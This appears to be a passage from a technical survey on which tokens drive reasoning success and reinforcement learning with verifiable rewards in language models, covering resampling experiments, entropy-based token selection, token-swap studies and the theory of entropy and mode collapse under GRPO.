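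The share of Qwen3 cliffs that were top choices, which was more than half, is therefore probably inflated, because false alarms fall mainly on ordinary tokens, and about 97% of those are top choices. Some top-choice cliffs can still be real. If a token has a 60% probability and leads to success 20% of the time, while the alternatives lead to success 80% of the time, writing it lowers the chance of success from 44% to 20%. The evidence is better for cliffs where the model sampled a token other than its top choice. Qwen3-8B had 17 of these, and substituting the top choice raised the success rate in 15.

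### Resampling whole sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled sentences instead of tokens in *Thought Anchors*. This takes less compute for long traces, and a sentence often corresponds to a step of reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

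For each sentence, the experiment compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from 100 that started just before it. The model often rewrites nearly the same sentence, which would make even an important sentence look unimportant. The comparison therefore counted only rewrites that differed in meaning, as judged by a numerical measure of sentence similarity.

Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where it went back to an earlier step, changed the final answers more than sentences in which it calculated or recalled a fact. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three bits. The expected success rate declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence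 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. The model eventually reached the correct answer, 19.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. By that measure, calculations appeared to matter most, and sentence 13 appeared to have no effect. A calculation can supply the number the model needs for an answer, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable. Resampling captures the plan's effect because it lets the model continue working.

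The importance of planning sentences seems to conflict with the finding that many critical tokens were numbers and operators. This may be because the reasoning model often checks its work and corrects arithmetic errors, while the base model that Lin and colleagues studied does so less. No one has tested this by applying both methods to the same traces. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. They chose problems on which success and failure were both likely, and influential sentences should be easiest to find in such problems. *Thought Branches*, a later paper from the same group, extends the resampling approach.

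*Thought Anchors* also leaves open whether the important sentences contain high-entropy tokens. A planning sentence might begin with a high-entropy word, or the plan might depend on a single noun in the middle.

### Changing the temperature at uncertain positions

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues tested high-entropy positions as a group. They had Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems with one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another everywhere else. They varied one temperature while holding the other at 1.

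Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at high-entropy positions gave far better results than raising it elsewhere, where it could make the model write nonsense. The researchers took these results as confirmation that high-entropy tokens act as forks.

A simpler explanation for the difference when raising the temperature is that several tokens are already plausible at a high-entropy position, so a more random choice usually produces another sensible word, while almost every alternative at a near-certain position is wrong. If one token has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the wrong one's probability to about 9%. An even choice between "so" and "thus" stays even at any temperature. The same pattern would therefore appear even if every high-entropy position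 were a choice between synonyms.

Lowering the temperature is a more interesting test because it shows that the model benefits from some randomness at uncertain positions. Part of the difference between these positions and the rest is mechanical, since half of all positions are so close to certain that a lower temperature barely affects them. Less randomness could also harm a long trace by making the model repeat itself, even if no single token is a decision. Because the experiment changes about a fifth of all positions at once, it cannot show which of them matter, but swapping individual tokens between two models can.

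### How far entropy predicts the effect of a token

The formula for the drop in success implies that a token can have a large effect only if the model was somewhat uncertain about writing it, so entropy is useful for ruling out low-entropy positions.

It is much less useful for identifying forks. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens above the near-certain threshold were about seven times as likely to be cliffs as tokens below it. But the model's 230 traces contained only 127 cliffs. Even if those traces averaged just 200 tokens, fewer than 1% of the tokens above the threshold would be cliffs.

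The chance of a cliff depends on which token the model draws as well as on the entropy, which is the same whichever token is drawn. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its top choice at an uncertain position, a cliff was slightly less common than for the average token, but when it wrote any other token there, a cliff was 11 times as common as average.

In GPT-3.5, Bigelow and colleagues found only a very slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the probability that it marked a change point. This may be partly because the test can place a break on the token after the one that caused the change. For example, the effect of writing "Mia" appears fully only at the next position, where "Sara" is nearly certain.

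*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses entropy to select candidate positions, then substitutes tokens at each one and samples continuations to see whether the choice has an effect. This test removes positions where the model's probability is merely split between tokens such as "company" and "company's".

Such a list can still miss forks if the entropy cutoff is too high. For example, Wang and colleagues' top-20% cutoff would exclude the dropped minus sign described earlier.

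## Which tokens reward training changes, and which it needs

Rewriting a trace shows which tokens matter in one fixed model, but not how training affected them. To study that, researchers compare a model's predictions before and after RLVR, and they run RLVR on only some of the tokens to see how much of the improvement remains.

### Uncertainty before and after training

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the same model after RLVR. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions where a group's answers are all right or all wrong, and drops the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under standard settings, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% within one batch of training data. DAPO raises that limit to 28%, a change known as clip-higher.

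The trained model answered each question from six mathematics benchmarks 16 times. The researchers then ran the base model and several intermediate versions over the same text and marked the 20% of positions where each version's entropy was highest. The base model and the final model shared 86.67% of these positions, whereas two unrelated sets of that size would share about 20%. The overlap with the base model was 98.7% at training step 112, about 93% from step 160 to step 800, and close to its final level by step 864.

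RLVR therefore left the model uncertain in mostly the same places. This is not surprising if much of the uncertainty comes from grammar, which training on mathematics is unlikely to change much. The overlap also doesn't measure which tokens the model prefers. If the base model writes "so" with probability 0.6 and "wait" with probability 0.4, and training swaps the two probabilities, the entropy stays the same.

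In this run, the higher a position's entropy was in the base model, the more it tended to rise during training, while entropy at low-entropy positions hardly changed. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that RLVR suppresses alternatives. But the run used clip-higher, which is meant to keep entropy from collapsing, so the result may not hold for other training recipes.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, measured how far the predictions themselves moved. The base model, again Qwen3-14B, wrote the first 64 tokens of its answers to 32 mathematics problems by greedy decoding. Verma then compared each token's log-probability under the base model and under a version with 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The half of the tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 99.8% of the total change, the top 10% for 70.3%,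 and the top 5% for 49.9%.

Verma concludes that reinforcement learning changes almost only high-entropy tokens, or "fork tokens". The sample is only 2,048 tokens from one trained model, so the top 5% is about 100 tokens. All the tokens come from the openings of answers that can run to thousands of tokens. With thinking mode on, the same model scored 22% on AIME, down from 46% before training. Training evidently damaged the model's behaviour elsewhere, even though the confident tokens in these openings stayed stable.

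Some of the concentration also follows from arithmetic. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 scales the logits by the same factor at every position. With two possible tokens, this raises the log-probability of a 60% token by 0.039 but that of a 99.9% token by only 0.0008, a difference of almost 50 times. Training that made the model slightly more confident everywhere could therefore produce a similar pattern without targeting particular decisions.

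### Positions where the trained model disagrees with its base

The most detailed comparison is *Sparse but Critical*, by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba. The team took the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained with RLVR. One used DAPO, and the other used SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that holds the model closer to its starting point. Each trained model wrote answers to AIME problems, and the team ran the base model over the same text. At every position they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions:

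JS = ½ KL(base ∥ M) + ½ KL(trained ∥ M)

M is the average of the two distributions, and KL(P ∥ M) = Σ P log(P / M) measures how far P is from that average. The divergence is zero if the models assign the same probabilities and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 if they share no tokens with nonzero probability. With two possible tokens, a change from 80/20 to 35/65 gives 0.11, just above the 0.1 that the team treats as high.

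Divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The team first cut each distribution to the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability, to match how the models sampled their answers. The cut hides some changes. If training lowers a token's probability from 95% to 75%, only that token survives the cut in both models, so the divergence is zero instead of 0.04. But the team also found almost no divergence at the vast majority of positions when it used the full distributions.

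When the team fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 worked solutions from a DeepSeek-R1 dataset, this changed the model's predictions at many more positions than RLVR did. One likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate text it would not have written, while RLVR adjusts the probabilities of text the model produced.

On average, divergence was highest at the start of an answer and rose again slightly towards the end. The team connects the first peak with choices about the overall approach and the second with formatting and deciding when to stop. But individual answers varied a lot, with large changes throughout. A token's identity was a poor predictor of divergence. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but nearly all its occurrences were at positions that had barely changed. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also found that the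 largest updates fell mainly on high-entropy tokens. Numerals and mathematical symbols made up a slightly larger share of the most strongly updated tokens than words that structure an argument did.

SimpleRL made most of its large changes where the base model was already uncertain, while DAPO also overturned confident predictions. For example, a base model might put nearly all its probability on ending a solution at a point where the trained model goes on to check it.

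A comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggests that clip-higher is responsible. Both were trained with DAPO, one with the 28% limit on increases and the other with the standard 20%. With the looser limit, more of the large changes fell on positions where the base model had low entropy. Entropy at the changed positions also stayed higher after training than with the tighter limit, where it ended up low. So whether RLVR removes alternatives at these positions depends partly on the clipping limit developers choose.

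These results limit Verma's conclusion that training changes almost only uncertain tokens. Verma scored text that the base model had written, so the sample left out contexts that only the trained model reaches. A filter based on the base model's entropy would miss the confident predictions that DAPO overturned.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

A large change in probability may not affect the answer, so the Qwen Pilot Team also swapped tokens between the models. In the forward direction, the base model writes the answer, but the trained model picks the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold (0.03 to 0.1, depending on the test). The reverse direction inserts the base model's choices into the trained model's answer. The team also limited the number of swaps, after which the model writing the answer finished alone.

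The table gives the number of swaps needed to reach roughly the other model's accuracy. It leaves out swaps where both models would have written the same token. Accuracy is the average over 32 answers per problem.

| Test | Training method | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | over 25% |
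| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | under 4.5% |

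Replacing the base model's tokens with the trained model's wherever their choices clearly differ is bound to recover some of the accuracy gain, because the result is close to the trained model itself. The experiment is informative because so few replacements were needed. Changing thirteen tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above that of the SimpleRL model.

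This is the strongest evidence that the benefit of RLVR depends on a small share of tokens. But accuracy rose gradually as the team allowed more swaps. On AIME 2024, each changed token added an average of about 0.4 percentage points for SimpleRL and 0.13 for DAPO. The gains therefore come from dozens or hundreds of choices spread over an answer, not from one or two forks, although an average could still hide a few decisive tokens whose positions vary between answers.

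The reverse swaps are harder to interpret. On AIME 2025 they lowered both trained models' accuracy to slightly below the base model's, so mixing two models may itself do some damage. Separating that damage from the loss of what training had taught would require inserting equally plausible tokens from a third source.

The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable, and to a human reader some were interchangeable with the originals. The team takes this as a sign that a trace can be sensitive even to the choice between equivalent words. Choices like the one between "so" and "thus" would then be harmless less often than they seem. But the swaps change many tokens together, and testing a claim about particular synonyms requires substituting one token at a time, as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* does.

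### Where the replacement tokens come from

At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most probable token usually already ranked high in the base model. In about 30% of cases it was also the base model's most probable token, and only its probability had changed. It was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most probable tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

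The Qwen Pilot Team concludes that RLVR mostly selects among options the base model already had. The evidence supports this well for single tokens, but a series of plausible tokens can still form an improbable solution. If the base model gave each of 38 replacements a 30% chance, it would draw all 38 less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. Its chance of solving the problem is much higher, because other sequences of tokens also work. Still, we cannot tell from the top-three figure how often the base model would find the trained model's approach by itself.

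The team acknowledges that the rare exceptions may matter too. In the forward swaps for DAPO on AIME 2025, about 326 positions per answer exceeded the 0.1 threshold. If the favourite token at 5% of those positions had a very low probability under the base model, that would be about 16 tokens per answer, more than the 13 needed for SimpleRL's entire improvement on the same test.

The team also found that the two models' lists of most likely tokens overlapped by more than 80% for SimpleRL, and by somewhat less for DAPO, when the lists contained at least two tokens. Checking whether the alternatives survive training requires looking at their probabilities as well, because a token can stay in second place while its probability falls from 40% to 0.1%, after which the model would almost never write it.

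### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The second approach changes the training. Wang and colleagues ran DAPO on three Qwen3 base models but let only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch contribute to the update. The models still wrote complete answers and received the usual reward. The first number in each table cell is for training on all tokens, and the second is for training on the top 20%.

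| Base model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Average over six benchmarks | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy did not harm the 8B model and improved the two larger models. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% made it perform substantially worse. The researchers conclude that high-entropy tokens drive nearly all the improvement from RLVR, and that the other tokens may even hinder it.

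The 8B model did about equally well with a cutoff at the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens, and the larger models did only slightly worse at 10% than at 20%.

Something other than forks may explain the gains in the larger models. Training on the top 20% made answers 24% to 61% longer on average, and longer answers leave more room to check a result or try again. It also kept average entropy higher during training, which the researchers suggest helped the models explore. The published results give one score per configuration, with no spread across repeated training runs. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 32B model's 11-point gain on AIME 2025 means it solved about three more problems.

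Training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy probably failed in part because reinforcement learning compares what happens after different choices, and many of these tokens had almost no alternatives. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about half of all positions had practically one option. This training also lowered overall entropy considerably, which would have reduced exploration at the remaining positions.

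Other researchers select or treat tokens differently. *GMTS* (2026) keeps the tokens with the largest gradients, which would change the model most. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) trains on all tokens but puts different constraints on the low-entropy ones to preserve what the base model already knows.

### Random tokens, anchors and explorers

Training on 20% of the tokens may be enough even if they aren't chosen for their uncertainty. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a random 20% of tokens and reached an average accuracy of 42.60%, which is 97.8% of the 43.55% reached with all tokens.

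Training on a random sample of tokens works because every token in an answer receives the same score. A random fifth of a 5,000-token answer contains 1,000 tokens, and their average update points in roughly the same direction as the full one. High-entropy tokens may still be important, since the sample includes a fifth of those too, and different ones in each batch. But matching full training with 20% of the tokens, as Wang and colleagues' 8B model did, doesn't prove that the chosen 20% are special. The improvements in their 14B and 32B models are better evidence, and comparing them with training on a random sample of the same size would be useful.

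The choice of which tokens to leave out of training can still affect results. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) reports that training on only the first half of every answer did worse on most measures than training on whole answers.

Li and colleagues also sorted tokens by attention entropy, which is unrelated to the choice of next word. A language model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, when it computes the next one. If a is the weight on each of N visible tokens, then:

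attention entropy = −Σ a log a / log N

Attention entropy is near 0 if the model relies on a few earlier tokens and near 1 if it draws evenly on all of them. The researchers call the 20% of tokens with the lowest values in each answer "anchors" and the 20% with the highest values "explorers". Attention entropy had only a weak negative correlation with ordinary token entropy (−0.19).

They compared the selections in a second set of runs with more training data. MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's. The average covers four benchmarks.

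| Tokens used in the update | AIME | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83% | 71.80% | 34.39% |
| Random 20% | 8.12% | 70.91% | 33.70% |
| High token entropy only | 1.84% | 74.41% | 34.35% |
| Anchors only | 5.60% | 66.43% | 31.72% |
| Explorers only | 4.62% | 46.79% | 22.10% |

Training on anchors was stable but gave somewhat lower scores. Training on explorers collapsed in five of eight runs, with very short answers, unstable lengths or degraded reasoning. The other three runs averaged 12.31% on AIME, more than double the score from training on all tokens, which suggests that explorers may be useful for hard problems. But that average leaves out the failed runs, and a fair estimate of the method would include all eight.

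The row for high token entropy comes closest to repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment. The average again matched that of full training, but AIME accuracy was about two-thirds lower, whereas in the original experiment it was slightly higher. The two studies used the same base model and basic algorithm, but Li and colleagues used different training data and turned off DAPO's filter for uninformative groups. With full training, their model also solved far fewer AIME problems than the original one (5.83% against 25% to 33%). At such low scores, the drop from 5.83% to 1.84% amounts to only about one problem in a set of 30. This result casts doubt on whether the benefit for hard problems is general, but it doesn't overturn the results for the larger models.

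The researchers got better results when they kept all tokens but gave more weight to those with low attention entropy early in training and to those with high attention entropy later. Average accuracy rose to between 37.15% and 37.40%, depending on which layer supplied the attention weights. Reversing the order gave a similar average (36.85%) but lowered AIME accuracy from 9.75% to 3.78% at the same layer. A token's usefulness seems to change during training, so it may be a mistake to look for a fixed list of important tokens.

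### Two experiments with no clear effect

Papamichalis and Ruane separate uncertainty about connectives from uncertainty about content. In two preregistered experiments, they tested whether this distinction matters during training and found no effect in either.

The first experiment used six GRPO runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters to test which kind of entropy would fall. Average entropy fell by only 0.05 nats, too little to compare the drop in connectives with the drop in content. In the second experiment, pass@8 was 39.6% after training without a bonus, 43.2% with a bonus for total entropy and 38.0% with a bonus for content entropy. None of these differences was statistically significant.

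These null results are weak evidence against the idea that some tokens matter more than others in training. The models in the GRPO runs solved only 3% to 9% of problems on a single attempt, and most groups of answers provided no learning signal. With a 5% success rate and eight answers per group, for example, 66% of groups would contain no correct answer. Every token in such a group gets a score of zero, so choosing which tokens to update makes no difference. Papamichalis and Ruane say that a proper test needs five runs per condition and models that solve more than 30% of problems on a single attempt. They have not yet done such a test.

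Two runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a more frequent reward produced a small fall in entropy, about 0.13 nats. About 90% of that fall was in content tokens rather than connectives. Two runs are too few to rely on, and the fall was below the 0.15 nats set in advance as the minimum for a collapse. But if the pattern holds in larger models, watching for the loss of words like "wait" would miss most of the entropy that training removes.

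### Evidence beyond Qwen and mathematics

Wang and colleagues tried their method on one model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning failed at first because the base model solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself. They therefore fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then applied DAPO to the remaining problems. Training on the top 20% of tokens still did better than training on all of them, but both versions scored low on AIME 2024, and the researchers consider this result less convincing. Because the model was first trained to imitate Qwen's solutions, it is also not a fully independent test.

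The only test outside mathematics was LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The 32B model did better there when trained on the top 10% or 20% of tokens than when trained on all of them. All the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, so this result shows that the advantage carries over to programming, but it doesn't show that the same tokens would matter when training on code.

The finding that RLVR changes few predictions has somewhat broader support. The Qwen Pilot Team saw the same pattern in Mistral-Small-24B and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Verma notes that no one has measured this for his models when they use tools over several turns. In such tasks, a single choice of search query might matter more than any connective.

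### Why a training signal does not locate a decision

Suppose a model chooses between two continuations. It takes the first with probability p, and the chances of success afterwards are S₁ and S₂. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling and its limits on each update, the average push on the first continuation's logit is:

push = p × (1 − p) × (S₁ − S₂)

The last factor is how much the choice matters. The first two measure how evenly the model divides its attempts between the options, so the push can be small even when the choice matters a lot.

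For example, a model might use a method that succeeds 40% of the time in 99.9% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 90% of the time in the other 0.1%. The push towards the better method is 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.0005. The same model might check its work in half of its attempts, and checking might raise its success rate from 60% to 65%. The push towards checking is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125, which is 25 times as large. Training would mostly teach the model to check its work, although switching to the better method would raise its success rate by ten times as much.

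Reinforcement learning can most easily make progress at high-entropy tokens, but a choice that the model almost never varies can still determine the result. Conversely, if two words are equally likely to lead to success, reinforcement learning favors neither on average, however uncertain the model is between them. A group of tokens can still be useful for training even if most of them are choices like this.

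Training also changes the probabilities of tokens left out of the update. The model uses the same weights at every position, so an update from one token alters its predictions at others. Training only on connectives could therefore improve the model's algebra, and a successful run would not show that the choice of connectives had determined the outcome.

The Qwen Pilot Team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and weighted tokens by how much their probabilities had changed in the latest update. One version gave rapidly changing tokens up to 15% more weight, and the other gave them up to 15% less. Over three runs each, average accuracy was 45.05% with more weight and 44.92% with less, compared with 42.48% for ordinary DAPO. Either result alone might have looked like evidence about which tokens matter, but opposite changes in weight helped by almost the same amount.

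## Why rewarding correct answers can favour one branch: the theory

If a model has only two possible continuations and they are equally successful, reinforcement learning favours neither on average. If a third, worse continuation is possible, the update that removes it also shifts probability towards whichever good continuation was already more likely.

### The average update for one choice

Suppose the model takes branch i with probability p_i at a given position, and let r_i be the average reward that follows. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, r_i is the probability that branch i leads to a correct answer. The goal of training is to raise the average reward over all branches, r̄ = Σ p_j r_j.

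Now increase the logit of branch i by a small amount ε. Under the softmax formula, p_i rises by ε p_i (1 − p_i) and every other p_j falls by ε p_i p_j. Adding up the effects, the average reward changes by ε p_i (r_i − r̄). Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. With a learning rate η, the expected update is therefore

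change in logit i = η × p_i × (r_i − r̄)

The factor p_i appears because the model learns only from answers it samples, so a branch it takes twice as often gets twice the update.

Take three branches, where A and B always lead to a correct answer and C never does. The average reward is 0.9, and with η = 1 one update gives:

| Branch | Probability | r − r̄ | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
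| A (always right) | 0.600 | +0.1 | +0.06 | 0.614 |
| B (always right) | 0.300 | +0.1 | +0.03 | 0.298 |
| C (always wrong) | 0.100 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.088 |

A's probability rises relative to B's, although both are always correct. B becomes slightly less likely because its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average of the three logit changes (0.036).

Following the same rule in very small steps gives this path:

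| C | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| 1% | 79% | 20% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 10 |

The process slows as C disappears because there is less reward left to gain. C takes roughly nine times as long to fall from 1% to 0.1% as from 10% to 1%. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation speeds this up, but on average it multiplies all three updates by the same factor, so the path stays the same if nothing is clipped.

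Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of p_i/p_j changes at the rate p_i (r_i − r̄) − p_j (r_j − r̄). In the example, this rate is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03 in A's favour. They also trained a policy with GRPO in a small grid world with four equally rewarded regions, and it put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus.

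They conclude that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the optimisation algorithm. But once C is gone, a 50/50 split of A and B and a 99/1 split both earn a reward of 1, so the objective does not favour either split. The bias towards A comes from the factor p_i in the update. Natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities, drops that factor. It would raise the logits of A and B by 0.1 each, leaving the ratio of their probabilities at 2.

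Papamichalis and Ruane prove a similar result for connectives and content. If all tokens in each group have the same advantage (their reward relative to the average), natural policy gradient only moves probability between the groups, whereas the ordinary update also changes the relative probabilities of tokens within each group. Developers rarely use natural policy gradient on language models because it takes a lot of computation.

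The derivation assumes that each branch has its own adjustable logit and a fixed chance of success. A language model's weights are shared, so an update on one problem can raise or lower B on another. The success rates also change during training as the model gets better at completing the solutions it starts.

### How sampling noise can remove a good branch

Without C, the expected change is zero for both A and B. If both branches are always right, every answer in the group is correct and GRPO makes no update. If they sometimes fail, chance can make an update favour one branch. Suppose each branch succeeds half the time, and a group of eight answers contains four from each. By luck, three of the A answers and one of the B answers are correct. Correct answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, so A's scores add up to +2 and B's to −2, and the update favours A.

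The next group might favour B, but nothing in the update pulls the split back to where it started, since the expected change is also zero at 90/10 or 99/1. A branch that drifts to a very low probability may not be sampled again in the rest of the training run.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update misses a rare correct method altogether. If the model succeeds with probability μ, uses the rare method successfully with probability τ, and writes N answers per group, then:

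chance of a miss = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that no answer in the group uses the rare method successfully. The other two remove groups that are all correct or all wrong. With μ = 50% and τ = 2%, a miss happens in 48% of groups of 2, 84% of groups of 8, 52% of groups of 32 and 8% of groups of 128. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes, which are the ones developers can usually afford, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare method.

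When a group of sampled answers misses some of the correct ones, the correct answers it does include gain probability, and some of that probability can come from the correct answers it missed. Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of being correct rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions. They warn against treating the simulation's group sizes as predictions for language models. In their tests of language models on AIME 2025, GRPO with groups of 8 had a higher pass@1 than with groups of 2, but a lower pass@256.

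### When an update lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, connect the same update to entropy. For a small step,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × (r − r̄))

The covariance, which weights each branch by its probability, is positive when likelier branches tend to get larger updates. In the example it is 0.024, so one update lowers the entropy from 0.898 to about 0.874 nats.

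If C were the only correct branch, all three updates would keep their sizes but change sign, and entropy would rise by about 0.024 nats. So rewarding correct answers lowers entropy when the most likely branch is correct and raises it when an unlikely branch is correct. This is consistent with Cui and colleagues' finding that covariance was higher on problems the model usually solved than on hard ones.

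Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, give a threshold for single tokens. They use second-order Rényi entropy, −log Σ p², where Σ p² is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. Raising a token's logit lowers this entropy if the token's probability is above Σ p² and raises it if the probability is below. In the example Σ p² = 0.46:

| Branch | Probability | Change in logit | Effect on Rényi entropy |
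|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (above 0.46) | +0.06 | −0.022 |
| B | 0.3 (below) | +0.03 | +0.006 |
| C | 0.1 (below) | −0.09 | −0.014 |

Nearly half of the net fall of 0.030 comes from making the wrong branch less likely, which is not a problem. The result assumes a very small step on one token at a time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can fail with high learning rates or an optimiser that carries momentum over from earlier steps.

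The threshold also helps identify the tokens behind the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues scored every token in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B by multiplying how far its log-probability was from average by how far its GRPO score was from average. The mean over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. They conclude that a few outlier tokens drive the fall in entropy.

Their summary of the mechanism stresses likely tokens with a high advantage, but the outliers are probably something else. With eight answers per group, the highest possible score is about 2.65, and a token's log-probability can exceed the average by no more than the average entropy. A confident token in a correct answer could therefore reach 5.65 only if the average entropy were above 2 nats, which would be very high for mathematics. An unlikely token in a wrong answer gets there easily. Yu and colleagues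 found a matching pattern. In failed traces, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance, compared with 5% to 18% in successful ones. (One method had so many tied values that its "top 1%" held over half of the tokens.)

Much of the early fall in entropy may therefore come from training the model away from rare tokens in failed attempts. Some of these tokens are slips, but others could be the start of an unusual approach that happened to go wrong. This can be true even though *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that learning from wrong answers promotes exploration, while learning from correct ones sharpens existing patterns. Making a likely wrong token less likely frees probability for the alternatives, whereas making a rare one less likely removes an alternative.

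Both the rewards and the limits on each update affect entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that capping the increases for tokens in above-average answers lowers entropy, while capping the decreases for tokens in below-average answers raises it. The first result agrees with the Qwen Pilot Team's finding that a looser cap on increases left more entropy at the positions training had changed.

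The covariance formula has had mixed results in tests. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance in a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as a single action. It stayed positive throughout, and its curve resembled that of the entropy loss. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak rank correlations between the two. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses other optimisers. In the most recent test, Yu and colleagues compared successive saved versions of a model across 11 runs that did not fail. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with an R² of 0.937. Saved versions are further apart than single steps, so some noise may average out, but no one has confirmed that this explains the disagreement.

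### The law that trades entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relationship between entropy and accuracy:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the average token entropy on the training problems, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy would be 27% at 0.5 nats, 38% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero. Further training of the same kind cannot raise accuracy above the last figure, which is b − a.

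The law was fitted to training runs on mathematics and programming problems, using 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. The runs had no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

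The law makes impressive forecasts, but it doesn't establish that accuracy gains require a loss of entropy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and a curve with two free constants can often link two such quantities even if neither causes the other. Yu and colleagues showed that some of the entropy disappears simply because there are fewer failed traces. When Cui and colleagues restrained the updates on high-covariance tokens, entropy stayed over ten times higher than the baseline's plateau and accuracy was better than the baseline's, so the ceiling depends on the training recipe. They acknowledge that the law may not be universal, since other teams had seen different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training answers from another source.

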